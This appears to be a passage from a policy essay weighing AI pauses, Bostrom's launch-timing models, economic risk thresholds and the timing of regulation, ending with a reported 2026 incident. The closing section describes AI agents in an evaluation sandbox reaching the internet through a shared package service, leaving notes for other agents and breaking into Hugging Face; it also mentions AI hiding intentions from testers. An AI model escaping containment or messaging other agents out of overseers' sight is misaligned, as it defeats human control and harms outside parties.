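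*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries developing AI, with the follower six months behind the leader. The follower initially makes about 80% of its progress by picking up the leader's methods. If the leader stops, there is less and less to pick up, so the follower takes 12 months to catch up. The chance of a global catastrophe is 80% if both countries race at full speed, 27% if both pause for a year and do safety research, and 29% if only the leader does so. These figures are not estimates of the real danger, because they follow from inputs that Gan chose, including a 75% chance of catastrophe if one country develops AI alone at full speed.

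The unilateral pause does almost as well as the mutual one because the leader's own systems account for 67 of the 80 percentage points of risk in the race. But the leader would lose its lead if it paused alone for more than 12 months, whereas the two countries could pause together for longer. A two-year mutual pause reduces the risk to 7%.

These results also assume that the danger ends when the first country reaches the final level of capability, perhaps because it can then protect everyone from the other country's systems. The right-hand column of the next table shows what happens if the danger continues until both countries have reached that level.

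| Policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if the danger continues until both finish |
|---|---|---|
| **Both race** | 80% | 99% |
| **Leader pauses for a year for safety research** | 29% | 94% |
| **Leader pauses for a year and only serves customers** | 71% | 96% |
| **Leader alone follows a risk ceiling** | 97% | 99% |
| **Both pause for two years for safety research** | 7% | 79% |

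The leader's caution thus does a lot of good only if the leader's eventual success protects the world from the follower. Sharing safety research partly substitutes for that protection. If the danger continues until both finish, but the follower adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the unilateral pause leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe, compared with 94% without sharing.

A risk ceiling that only the leader follows makes things worse. With no rival, it reduces the danger from the leader's own systems from 75% to 65%. But it slows the leader late in development, when models are most dangerous, and lets the follower nearly catch up. Two very dangerous programmes then run at once. An early pause avoids this if the leader uses it for safety research and starts again before the follower catches up.

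If the companies in the leading country restrain themselves too much, the country loses its lead. Without a foreign rival, they could agree to spend only 0.06% of their computing power on capability research, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 6%. If they spent that little with a rival behind them, the rival would overtake them in about 14 months.

A mutual pause needs monitoring, because each country would gain by secretly continuing. Gan assumes that a country that catches the other cheating can resume development, which takes away much of the cheat's advantage. In Gan's main example, a 32% chance of detecting the lagging country's cheating in time is enough to deter it at the start of the pause. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the lagging country could catch up secretly in less than six months after two years, compared with 12 months at the start. Monitoring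 has to become more intensive to compensate, and after about 19 months it costs more than the agreement is worth to either country. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last about 32 months, and if it cost twice as much, no agreement would be possible.

The main example assumes lower risks than the 80% chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race. At 80%, a country that caught its rival cheating would rather stay paused than race, so its threat to resume isn't credible. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less dangerous, and rising monitoring costs end the agreement about four months later. If the chance of catastrophe for one country at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but both countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately.

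## What is lost if powerful AI is delayed

Delay may also cost lives. About 170,000 people die every day, mostly of disease and old age. If advanced AI would lead to cures, some of the people who die while governments hold it back would otherwise have lived. Inaction here means not building the technology. The argument has three steps:

1. People die every day of causes that advanced AI might cure.
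2. Delaying AI delays the cures, so more of these people die.
3. A delay is therefore worthwhile only if it makes AI safer by enough to make up for those deaths.

One can turn the third step into a rough number. At 170,000 a day, 62 million people die each year, or about 0.76% of everyone alive. Suppose that advanced AI will either kill everybody or save everybody who is still alive. If only the deaths of living people matter, a year's delay must then cut the chance of the first outcome by about three-quarters of a percentage point. (It can be less if the danger is high, because the people who die waiting might not have survived the launch either.)

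Opponents of a pause already use this argument in politics. In August 2026 the libertarian Cato Institute (2026) attacked US senator Bernie Sanders's call for a pause, arguing in part that AI development is key to medical breakthroughs. The most detailed version of the argument comes from a philosopher better known for warning about AI.

### Bostrom's go/no-go threshold

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for severe heart disease. The patient might die during the operation but will certainly die of the disease without it. Bostrom prefers this comparison to Russian roulette, which some writers use.

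The simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. With it, Bostrom assumes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it increases average remaining life when

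(1 − x) × 1400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1400 ≈ 97%

The threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If superintelligence also made each year of life twice as good, the threshold would rise to 67%.

The 97% threshold does not make a 96% chance of extinction acceptable. Launching at that risk would give each person a 4% chance of living another 1,400 years on average and a 96% chance of dying today. The expected 56 years are more than the 40 expected without launching, but hardly anyone would take the bet. Bostrom points out that few people would even accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. The model also leaves out the option of launching later, when the danger might be lower.

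### How long to wait

In the next model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed proportion each year, but people may die before the launch. Waiting a little longer is worthwhile as long as

k × p > m₀ × (1 − p) − m₁

Here p is the current risk that a launch kills everyone, and k is the rate at which that risk falls (about 0.105 if it falls by 10% a year). The model sets people's annual chance of dying at m₀ = 1/40 before the launch and m₁ = 1/1400 after a successful one. The left side is how much safer the launch becomes in a year. The right side is the chance of dying in that year and missing a launch that would have worked, minus a small allowance for the year of ordinary life.

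Suppose the risk is 50% and falls by 10% a year. Waiting reduces it by about 5 percentage points in the first year, while the loss from delay is equivalent to only about 1.2 points, so people should wait. At a risk of 20%, waiting gains about 2.1 points and loses 1.9, so it is barely worthwhile. The gain and loss are equal at a risk of about 19%, which is when, under the model, launching is best.

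The table shows the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last two columns use a 3% discount rate, which gives each year 3% less weight than the year before.

| Annual fall in risk | 20% initial risk | 50% initial risk | 20% initial risk, discounted | 50% initial risk, discounted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1%** | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 29.1 years |
| **10%** | 8 months | 9.4 years | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
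| **50%** | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| **90%** | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Very slow and very fast safety progress both favour an earlier launch. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, a year's wait gains half a percentage point and loses 1.2 percentage points, so there is no reason to wait. If it falls by 90% a year, researchers remove most of the danger in the first two years, and further waiting gains almost nothing. The longest waits are justified at rates in between, when progress is fast enough to be useful but takes years to remove most of the danger. Discounting usually lengthens the wait because it reduces the value of the extra centuries of life that are the reason to hurry.

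The model probably exaggerates the cost of a short delay. A constant 1-in-40 annual chance of dying would kill about 200 million people in the first year, more than three times as many as really die. The average of 40 years left is about right, but most people alive today are fairly young, so most of their deaths are decades away. With the real death rate of 0.76% in the inequality and nothing else changed, people should wait until the risk falls to about 6%, not 19%. Starting from 20%, that takes about 11 years instead of 8 months. The death rate of people now alive will rise as they age, which shortens the wait somewhat, but the wait is still much closer to ten years than to one.

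### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up once researchers can study a system that is ready to launch, then slow down after they have solved the easier problems. In one scenario, the risk falls at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years after such a system exists, 25% for the next year, 5% for the following five years and 2% after that. If the initial risk is 20% or 50%, the best pause is 1.3 years, ending when the rate drops to 5%. If the initial risk is 80% or more, the best pause is 6.3 years.

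Bostrom advises being "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly, then be ready to pause before deploying it fully. In a scenario where the system would normally be five years away and the risk is 20%, the ideal policy would be to reach the capability immediately, pause for 1.3 years, and then launch, 3.7 years before the system would otherwise have existed.

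Testing has option value, and it can lengthen or shorten the wait before launch. When Bostrom's model includes safety tests that give imperfect information about the risk, the average wait rises from 3.9 to about 5 years in one scenario and falls from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another.

The advice relies on developers being able to stop once they reach the harbour, when the system is finished but not yet launched. Bostrom most favours a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead on extra precautions. Yet he puts the current lead at a few months, and his model often recommends a pause of more than a year. Racing to finish the system does not lengthen that lead. A finished system may also be dangerous before launch. OpenAI's agents, for example, broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation.

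### How much depends on the medical gains

The assumed medical gains are far larger than those in existing forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected rapid AI progress to save about a million lives in 2050, which is less than 2% of the deaths that now occur each year. The forecast covers only three diseases, so AI could save more lives than that. But for people to live anywhere near 1,400 years, AI would have to stop them from ageing, which no treatment has come close to doing.

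The gains may also take time. Bostrom doubts that AI systems just short of superintelligence would reduce death rates quickly, because new treatments need long clinical trials and then have to reach people around the world. In his model, however, the death rate falls as soon as superintelligence is launched. Even if the cures arrived a fixed ten years after the launch, delaying the launch by a year would still postpone them by a year.

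Whether the cures require superintelligence matters more. A government could halt the training of the most powerful models while letting biologists use AlphaFold and similar tools. If medicine had already cut the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, the best pause in the scenario above would rise from 1.3 to 6.3 years at an initial risk of 50%, and to almost 15 years with a lower discount rate. Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait but gives no probability for it.

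An economic model confirms how much depends on medicine. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of extinction a society should accept for the sake of faster growth. In the simplest version, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. Society should keep using it as long as

g/δ > v(c)

Here g is the growth rate, δ is the annual chance of extinction, and v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. An average American's year of life is worth about $250,000 and annual consumption is about $40,000, so v(c) is about 6. This is below g/δ, which is 10, so the society should start using AI. As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to their consumption, and the society should stop using AI when v(c) reaches 10.

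How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and the society should use AI for 40 years, until people are 55 times richer, accepting a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit however rich people become, and the society should stop after four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2% instead of 1%, g/δ is only 5, and the society should never start using AI.

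Jones also calculates the largest one-time risk of extinction worth taking, under three assumptions about what AI would bring.

| What AI brings | γ close to 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **10% annual growth** | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| **Unlimited consumption immediately** | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| **10% annual growth and half the death rate** | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In this model, even unlimited wealth justifies little risk for people whose well-being has an upper limit. Halving the death rate justifies a great deal of risk, because it doubles life expectancy from 100 years to 200, and extra years of life don't lose value as extra possessions do. Someone who expects AI to bring prosperity but only modest medical progress should therefore accept at most a few per cent risk, unless their γ is close to 1.

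The basic model in *The AI Dilemma* doesn't include the option to wait for safer AI. Houlden (2024) extends the model to include it, and after a correction to the code in August 2025, its results favor a pause in some cases.

By the usual measures, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of US economic output per head. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) finds that this value justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing existential risk from AI in most of the scenarios considered, even if future generations are given no weight.

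### Who gains, and who agreed to the risk

An average hides large conflicts of interest over when to launch powerful AI. A healthy 20-year-old will probably survive a 15-year wait for a safer launch, but an 85-year-old probably won't. Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have less to lose and should generally prefer an earlier date. If society gives extra weight to the worst off, the best date for society as a whole is also earlier. Jones similarly finds that poorer people should accept more risk for higher living standards.

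Both arguments assume that the people with the most to gain would receive the benefits. Malaria and tuberculosis still kill many people, although both are treatable. A therapy for ageing might reach rich countries years before poor ones, while an AI catastrophe would kill people in rich and poor countries at the same time. The worst off would then bear the full risk but get a delayed or partial benefit, which weakens the case for hurrying on their behalf.

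One could also deny that very long lives are so valuable. On what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view, it is unfortunate to die before about 70, but living much longer is not much better. This would favour a later launch, because the young have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects the view, partly because of a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value the time they have left, though it is little help in judging the value of living past 1,200.

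The comparison with surgery is weakest on consent. A heart patient decides whether to risk their own life, but whoever launches superintelligence risks everyone's, including those who would refuse. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the case for accelerating AI abhorrent in present circumstances, although at 58 he has more to gain from faster AI development than most people. He worries that AI will kill him before he is 65.

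Sick people don't consent to a delay either. Some opponents of a pause compare a government that blocks AI-driven medicine to someone who holds a gun to a surgeon's head. The comparison would be fair if the operation endangered only a patient who had agreed to it. If it might kill everyone in the hospital, the other patients would have a strong claim to stop it, which the sick patient's need would not automatically override. Consent therefore doesn't determine when to launch powerful AI, but it is a reason to want more safety than a calculation of average lifespan would justify, and to doubt that a company should decide alone.

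### People who do not exist yet

So far the argument has counted only people alive now. Many philosophers think future generations matter too, and counting them can change the answer completely. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) begins with what looks like an overwhelming case for speed. If humanity could settle the surrounding galaxies, every second of delay would lose more than ten trillion potential lives, even on a conservative estimate.

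Galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of 10 million years would lose only 1% of a billion-year future, whereas extinction would lose all of it. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would therefore be worth a delay of over 10 million years. Someone who wants as many good lives as possible should put safety far ahead of speed.

If only people alive now count, the same percentage point justifies a delay of little more than a year.

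Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) already said that someone who cares mainly about existing people would have to balance extinction against death from old age, and should put more emphasis on speed. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) works out that balance and leaves future generations for later work, so it does not reverse his earlier position. In an online discussion of the 2026 paper, Bostrom wrote that he would not endorse its standpoint as the right one all things considered, but he thinks it may be one part of a more complex view. A critic in the same discussion expected people to quote the paper as a vague case for acceleration anyway.

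Many people alive today care about the future, so it matters even if we count only living people. Parents want their children and grandchildren to have good lives, and people with no children may still want humanity to survive. A calculation that adds up years of life leaves out these wishes.

Someone who counts future people would not necessarily wait millions of years either, because humanity could die out from something else in the meantime. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares the danger from launching AI with other dangers that build up during a delay. If those others amount to 0.1% a year, waiting makes sense only while it reduces the danger from AI by more than about 0.1 percentage points a year. In that model, launching AI can easily be a rational gamble for humanity even at a risk of a few per cent. The figure of 10 million years measures how much a percentage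 point of risk is worth, and nobody expects safety research to take that long.

Matthew Barnett, who writes about AI and wants to speed it up, makes the most direct attack on the 2003 argument. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), he bases his case on faster medical progress, greater prosperity and new products for the billions of people alive today. He says that in his experience, hardly anyone asks about effects over the next few billion years except in debates about AI.

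He has also argued that extinction caused by AI differs from extinction caused by an asteroid. An asteroid could leave no civilisation, but AI systems that replaced humanity might build their own. If their lives had moral value, most of the value of the future might survive. In his view, people who ignore this are favouring their own species. He agrees that the death of everyone alive would be a terrible loss, but says it should be weighed against the lives that faster AI could save.

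His critics reply that the AI systems might not be conscious, or might fill the universe with things that have no value. Nobody knows, but his argument requires more than the possibility that an AI civilisation would be valuable. Even if it were worth half as much as a human one, avoiding a one-percentage-point risk of replacement would still justify a delay of 5 million years. Future generations would stop affecting the comparison only if an AI civilisation were worth about as much as ours, on average.

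### Whether a pause would end

Even a pause that looks worthwhile in theory could backfire. Bostrom says his models don't by themselves support any particular policy, and he lists more than a dozen ways a pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might conclude that it had been pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. Development might move to less careful companies or countries, or into secret military projects. If chips and algorithms kept improving, developers might make a sudden and dangerous leap when the pause ended. A temporary pause might also become permanent.

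Barnett is particularly worried about that last possibility. In 2023 he estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI for more than ten years with no fixed end date. If a government required proof of safety before lifting a pause, he doubted that anyone could provide it within decades, because an AI system might hide its intentions from its testers. A longer pause would also mean a larger leap in AI when it ended, which would give governments another reason not to end it. He is less certain about brief pauses, and has suggested compulsory liability insurance and licences for powerful systems as alternatives.

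Supporters of a pause answer that most of these are ways a pause could fail, and that better design could avoid some of them. For example, an international agreement could cover chips and research as well as training, so that capabilities did not build up during the pause. They also reject a fixed end date, because they want the pause to last until there is broad agreement that continuing is safe or worth the risk. These answers address the risk of a sudden leap better than they address Barnett's worry. If experts still disagree after ten years, as they do now, a pause that requires agreement will continue, and the deaths caused by delay will continue with it.

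Some supporters want a much shorter pause, of five years or less. They think that, at the right time, it could halve the danger because researchers would get so much more done. At the present death rate, about 4% of the people now alive would die in five years. If AI either kills or saves everyone, and a five-year pause halved the risk, more of them would survive with the pause than without it if the initial risk were above about 7%. If the pause reduced the risk by only a tenth, the initial risk would have to be above about 28%. Barnett thinks acceleration is the better personal choice for people who put the risk of extinction below about 15%, and that delay is reasonable for those who think it very high.

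## Regulating before or after the evidence of harm

A government that rejects a pause still has to decide when to regulate the AI that companies keep building. It could write rules now, based on forecasts, or wait until an AI system has done visible harm. In this section, "inaction" means not regulating.

### Permissionless innovation

The American policy analyst Adam Thierer has long defended *permissionless innovation*, the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear. Thierer applies it to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the blog Technology Liberation Front. Thierer argues that the precautionary principle treats a new product as harmful until someone proves it safe, and that the law should presume the opposite.

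Thierer regards this as the same idea as the *proactionary principle*, which the philosopher Max More proposed as a rival to the precautionary principle. More wants policymakers to protect people's freedom to innovate while "thinking and planning intelligently for collateral effects". Anyone who wants a restriction has to justify it and count the opportunities it would destroy. This is roughly the Wingspread statement with the burden of proof reversed. He also wants restrictions to be proportionate to the likelihood and size of the harm. If nobody can state the likelihood, the technology will probably go ahead, because the burden of proof is on those who want to restrict it.

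The main argument for permissionless innovation is that people learn more from trial and error than from forecasting. Engineers find out how a product fails by using it, and then fix it. Officials who try to list the failures in advance will forbid some harmless things and miss some harms. Their rules may also outlast the reasons for them. Thierer cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte, which found that the US government had never updated 68% of its federal regulations, though some of those may still work well. Thierer prefers lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law, which mostly apply after something has gone wrong.

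*Regulators Should Allow the Greatest Space for AI Innovation*, in Communications of the ACM, makes another version of the case by counting the people who die while regulators delay. It attributes up to 15,000 deaths to the slow US approval of misoprostol, an ulcer drug, in the 1980s. It also cites a model of driverless cars in which a 5% regulatory delay leads to 15,500 extra road deaths and a 25% delay to 112,400. The article predicts that driverless cars will prevent up to 90% of road deaths. If they prevent fewer, delaying them would cause fewer deaths.

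Thierer makes an exception for harms that are highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly life-threatening. He considers the strictest precautions appropriate for these, and gives autonomous weapons as an example. If being catastrophic or irreversible is enough on its own, the harms described in most warnings about powerful AI qualify. But Thierer also expects critics to prove the danger with a formal analysis of risks and benefits, which needs probabilities that nobody has. So he and the advocates of precaution could agree about autonomous weapons and most AI products but still disagree about how much proof to demand before regulating the most powerful general-purpose systems.

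### The argument for waiting in 2026

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10%. Daniel Castro responded in the Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* that such estimates have no empirical basis, because the event has no precedent and no model converts today's AI capabilities into a probability of extinction. He compares the fear of AI to earlier fears that tiny self-copying machines would consume the world, or that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator, would create a black hole.

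Castro accepts that AI already makes fraud and cyberattacks easier and wants more testing, monitoring and security research. He sees uncertainty about the larger dangers as a reason to do research, not to slow down. More capable AI might also make safety research easier, for example by finding flaws in other systems.

The collider's safety is weak evidence about the safety of AI, because AI researchers have nothing comparable to the evidence that reassured physicists. Physicists could check the fear of black holes against a well-tested theory and against natural collisions at higher energies, which had never destroyed a planet.

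In *Regulating What We Do Not Understand*, a software engineer writing as prof serious (2026) worries more about how early rules affect what people can learn about a technology. Officials restrict the technology because they don't understand it, and the restriction then prevents the experiments that would help them understand it. Engineers may also build systems around a mistaken rule, and those systems can be harder to change than the rule itself. Established companies are organised and visible, while the people who would gain from a new competitor often don't know that they would. The essay suggests that loud warnings about AI may therefore help the companies already in the lead.

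As an alternative, it proposes an observatory that collects data on how people use AI, along with reports of accidents and near misses. The observatory would alert agencies that can quickly change or restrict a system. This requires more than the term "permissionless innovation" suggests. Companies have reasons to hide their near misses, so the observatory would probably need a law that makes them report. A government that wants to base regulation on evidence may have to pass that law early to collect the evidence.

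In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) also starts from ignorance about future harms. Howell argues that no rule can be written to prevent a harm nobody can foresee, so some harm is inevitable while society learns, and therefore favours insurance and other forms of compensation after the harm. This could work well for a faulty AI accountant, but it works badly when the damage exceeds what any insurer or company could pay, and it can't compensate victims who have died.

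### The case for early rules

Supporters of early regulation answer that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act on it, as Collingridge warned. This is partly because institutions are slow. The EU's AI Act became law in August 2024, but its rules on identifying chatbots and AI-generated images took effect only in the summer of 2026, according to the think tank CEPA. A government that starts drafting rules after a disaster may face another before they apply.

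Delay can also be harmful because AI systems are connected to each other and to other systems. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, point out that many products rely on the same few underlying models, so a flaw in one model can appear at once in every product that uses it. Failures can then spread, as when a power cut takes down the internet and the loss of the internet causes more power cuts. Kolt and colleagues argue that the case for intervening can get weaker as information improves, because a late intervention may no longer work. Closing a border can keep a new disease out if officials act before they know much about it, but does little once the disease is everywhere.

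The benefit of stopping a fault early depends on how fast it spreads. Suppose a fault initially affects ten computer systems, and the number doubles every day. After five days it affects 320 systems, and after ten days 10,240. A safeguard that lets engineers stop the fault after five days instead of ten saves 9,920 systems. If running the safeguard costs as much per day as losing one system, it is worthwhile even if such a fault happens only once in 27 years.

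If the fault spreads by 10% a day instead, it affects about 16 systems after five days and 26 after ten. The safeguard then saves only ten systems, and is worthwhile only if faults occur at least every ten days or so. In the first case, each day of delay multiplies the damage, while the burden of the safeguard grows by only a fixed amount a day. This is the best argument for adopting the safeguard before anyone has seen a fault.

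The argument doesn't apply to every early rule. Keeping logs or limiting which systems an AI agent can reach imposes a fairly steady burden. But improvements in technology also build on each other, so if a rule slows learning, as a cap on AI capabilities could, the losses may compound too. The example also assumes that officials know which safeguard would work. Kolt and colleagues want rules to adapt as evidence arrives, but note that existing frameworks don't specify what evidence would change them. It is unclear, for instance, what evidence would lead the EU to remove a use of AI from its high-risk list.

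### Liberty and unquantified risks

Some opponents of early rules say that governments shouldn't limit anyone's freedom because of risks nobody can quantify. AI Snake Oil, a newsletter by computer scientists, argued in 2024 that the state should not restrict people because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and that estimates of the chance of extinction from AI were too unreliable to guide policy.

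In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, a reply on the law and national security website Lawfare, the legal scholar Matthew Tokson (2024) objects that the principle would rule out much existing law. Governments act against climate change and pandemics without precise probabilities, and reasonable people dispute many of the beliefs behind ordinary regulations. The objection seems right, since the lead industry could have used the same principle in 1980, when it argued that doctors had not reached a consensus.

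Tokson also defends the estimates of extinction risk. One can estimate the risk by breaking it into parts and multiplying their probabilities. The parts include whether developers build AI more capable than people, whether its goals conflict with ours, and whether a species dies out when a more capable one displaces it. Each part has some precedent. AI already beats people at many tasks, existing systems often pursue goals their makers didn't intend, and humans have driven other species extinct at 100 to 1,000 times the earlier rate.

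This is less convincing, because Castro breaks the danger into parts to show the opposite. In his version, AI must become vastly more capable, acquire goals that conflict with ours, gain autonomy and resources, escape detection or containment, and overcome every remaining obstacle. If each step has a 60% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all five is about 8%. If each has a 30% chance, it is about 0.2%. We can't determine from precedents which figure is closer, so the method clarifies the disagreement without resolving it. Tokson also cites a survey in which most AI experts gave extinction or something similar at least a 10% chance. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a much smaller catastrophe a 10% chance, and only if progress was rapid.

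Another problem with the appeal to liberty is that a company that runs a dangerous system puts other people at risk without asking them, and even people who value freedom highly usually let the state protect third parties. The argument still supports the claim that weak evidence justifies only light restrictions. Making companies report accidents takes away much less freedom than forbidding them to train a model, so it needs much less evidence.

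### What the historical record can show

Both sides appeal to history. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, Hansen and Tickner reviewed 88 alleged false alarms and accepted only four. Their definition was strict. Authorities had to have acted against a suspected danger, and later evidence had to give "high confidence" (at least 67%) that the danger did not exist. About a third of the cases turned out to be real dangers, and the evidence for about another third was still uncertain. Uncertain cases did not count as false alarms, however long the restriction had lasted.

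Among the cases that were either false alarms or real dangers, about one in eight was a false alarm. That still suggests critics of regulation exaggerate, but it is much less reassuring than four in 88.

Acting on a warning can also be reasonable even if it turns out to be a false alarm. In 1976 a new flu strain infected soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey. It resembled the one that had killed at least 40 million people in 1918 and 1919, and the US government set aside $135 million to provide enough vaccine for everyone. About 40 million people were vaccinated, some died as a result of the programme, and the epidemic never came. But the flu pandemic of 1968 had killed about 33,000 Americans and cost the country $3.9 billion. Counting only the money, a programme that could prevent another such pandemic was worth paying for if the chance of one was above about 3.5%.

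One of the government's advisers had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. Others thought distributing it would then take too long. In 1957 the flu had arrived early, and doctors had given only about a quarter of the doses before the main outbreaks. Storing the vaccine would have avoided the deaths it caused in 1976, but in a year like 1957 the delay could have led to many more deaths.

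Asbestos is a classic example of a missed warning. A British factory inspector reported the harm from its dust in 1898. Britain began to control the dust in factories in 1931, and banned the last common form of asbestos in 1999. "Late Lessons from Early Warnings", published by the European Environment Agency in 2001, cites an estimate that the Netherlands would have had about 34,000 fewer victims if it had banned asbestos in 1965 instead of 1993. In 1965, scientists suspected but had not proved that asbestos caused a cancer called mesothelioma. The disease usually appears decades after exposure. Trial and error is a poor way to learn about such a product, because millions of people may have been exposed before the first harm appears.

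The volume contains 14 case studies of harmful inaction by regulators, according to edie's *Precautionary principle important for decision-makers, new research shows*. They help explain how warnings go unheeded, but because the editors chose them as examples of failure, they can't show how often regulators fail.

Harms that regulation prevents leave no record, and neither do safe technologies that nobody was allowed to build. If Britain had banned asbestos in 1900, nobody would have counted the lives saved, and historians might now regard the ban as an overreaction. The known cases are mostly harms that regulators failed to prevent and restrictions that they later withdrew, and nobody knows how representative those cases are.

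Comparing countries sometimes shows the effect of regulating early. The United States largely escaped the birth defects caused by the drug thalidomide because an official held up its approval. Birth defects in countries that sold the drug showed how much harm the delay prevented. A worldwide AI catastrophe or a worldwide ban would leave no unaffected country to compare with.

### Deaths after the nuclear shutdowns

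The effects of restricting a technology are easier to measure when it is already in use. After the accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in March 2011, Japan shut down all its reactors within 14 months. Neidell, Uchida and Veronesi (2019) traced the consequences in *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle*. Power companies burned imported fossil fuels instead, which raised electricity prices by about 10% in regions that had used little nuclear power and by almost 40% in some that had relied on it. People responded by using less electricity, especially in winter. The researchers compared deaths at different temperatures and prices and found that higher prices made very cold weather deadlier.

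A brief for the Cato Institute estimates that Japan's nuclear shutdown after the Fukushima accident caused at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 in the country's 21 largest cities, which have 28% of its population. If the shutdown caused deaths at the same rate in the rest of the country, the total was about 4,600. The brief cites projections of 130 deaths from the accident's radiation and an estimate of 1,232 deaths from the evacuation, and concludes that the shutdown probably killed more people than the accident.

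The deaths from the shutdown are better compared with those from future accidents it might have prevented, because closing other reactors couldn't save anyone from an accident that had already happened. That comparison also counts against the shutdown. At 4,600 deaths in four years, it would have had to prevent an accident as deadly as Fukushima, including the evacuation, almost every year to prevent as many deaths as it caused. Someone who thought a far worse accident was likely, perhaps one near Tokyo, could still defend the shutdown.

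The total number of deaths is uncertain, and estimates are far apart. He and Tanaka (2023), in *Energy Saving May Kill*, studied the government's campaigns to save electricity after the shutdown. They found that people used less air conditioning and that more of them died, particularly on very hot days. EPIC, an energy institute at the University of Chicago, gives their estimate as 7,710 deaths a year from 2011 to 2015. Neidell and colleagues had found only small effects from heat, but they studied prices rather than campaigns, so the two studies could both be right.

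Germany closed about half of its nuclear capacity after the same accident. In *The private and external costs of Germany's nuclear phase-out*, Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha trained a machine-learning model on hourly data from German power plants to predict how much each plant would have produced if the reactors had stayed open, then compared the predictions with what happened. Coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power. They estimate the cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from fossil fuels. Their 2019 draft had put the cost at about $12 billion a year, and the Washington Examiner reported the draft's death toll in *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year*.

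Even the lower figure is hard to justify by the accidents avoided. If a major accident cost, say, €500 billion, the closures would have to reduce the annual chance of one by 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points to be worth their cost. Jarvis and colleagues think policymakers would have to greatly overestimate the danger to believe the closures were worthwhile.

Hansen and Tickner had considered whether an earlier case, the halt in building US reactors after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, was a false alarm, and concluded that it was not. They pointed out that the danger of accidents was real, that waste and high costs also mattered, and that no law had imposed the halt. But a restriction that responds to a real danger can still kill more people than it saves, and checking only whether the danger was real will not reveal this.

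These studies are strong evidence that precaution can cause deaths. They are much weaker evidence for waiting until harm appears, because Japan and Germany both acted after a disaster, and closed reactors that had not failed. Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*, notes that 81% of Germans supported the phase-out in a 2015 survey, and suggests that people notice the danger of a nuclear accident more than deaths from pollution, which are hard to trace to any one power plant. A government that waits for an AI disaster could overreact in the same way.

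### The break-in at Hugging Face

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how the argument over timing applies to AI. OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which an AI agent must break into software and retrieve a hidden code, called a flag. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to see what the models could do. It ran the agents in *sandboxes*, isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. But the agents could install software through a shared service called Artifactory, which was connected to the internet.

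The trouble had started two months earlier, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note in Artifactory for other agents, and two weeks later an agent used the service to reach the internet. An OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the people who later had to respond did not understand its significance. On 4 July the agents overloaded Artifactory and crashed it. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the agents' message board, and thought it had fixed the problem.

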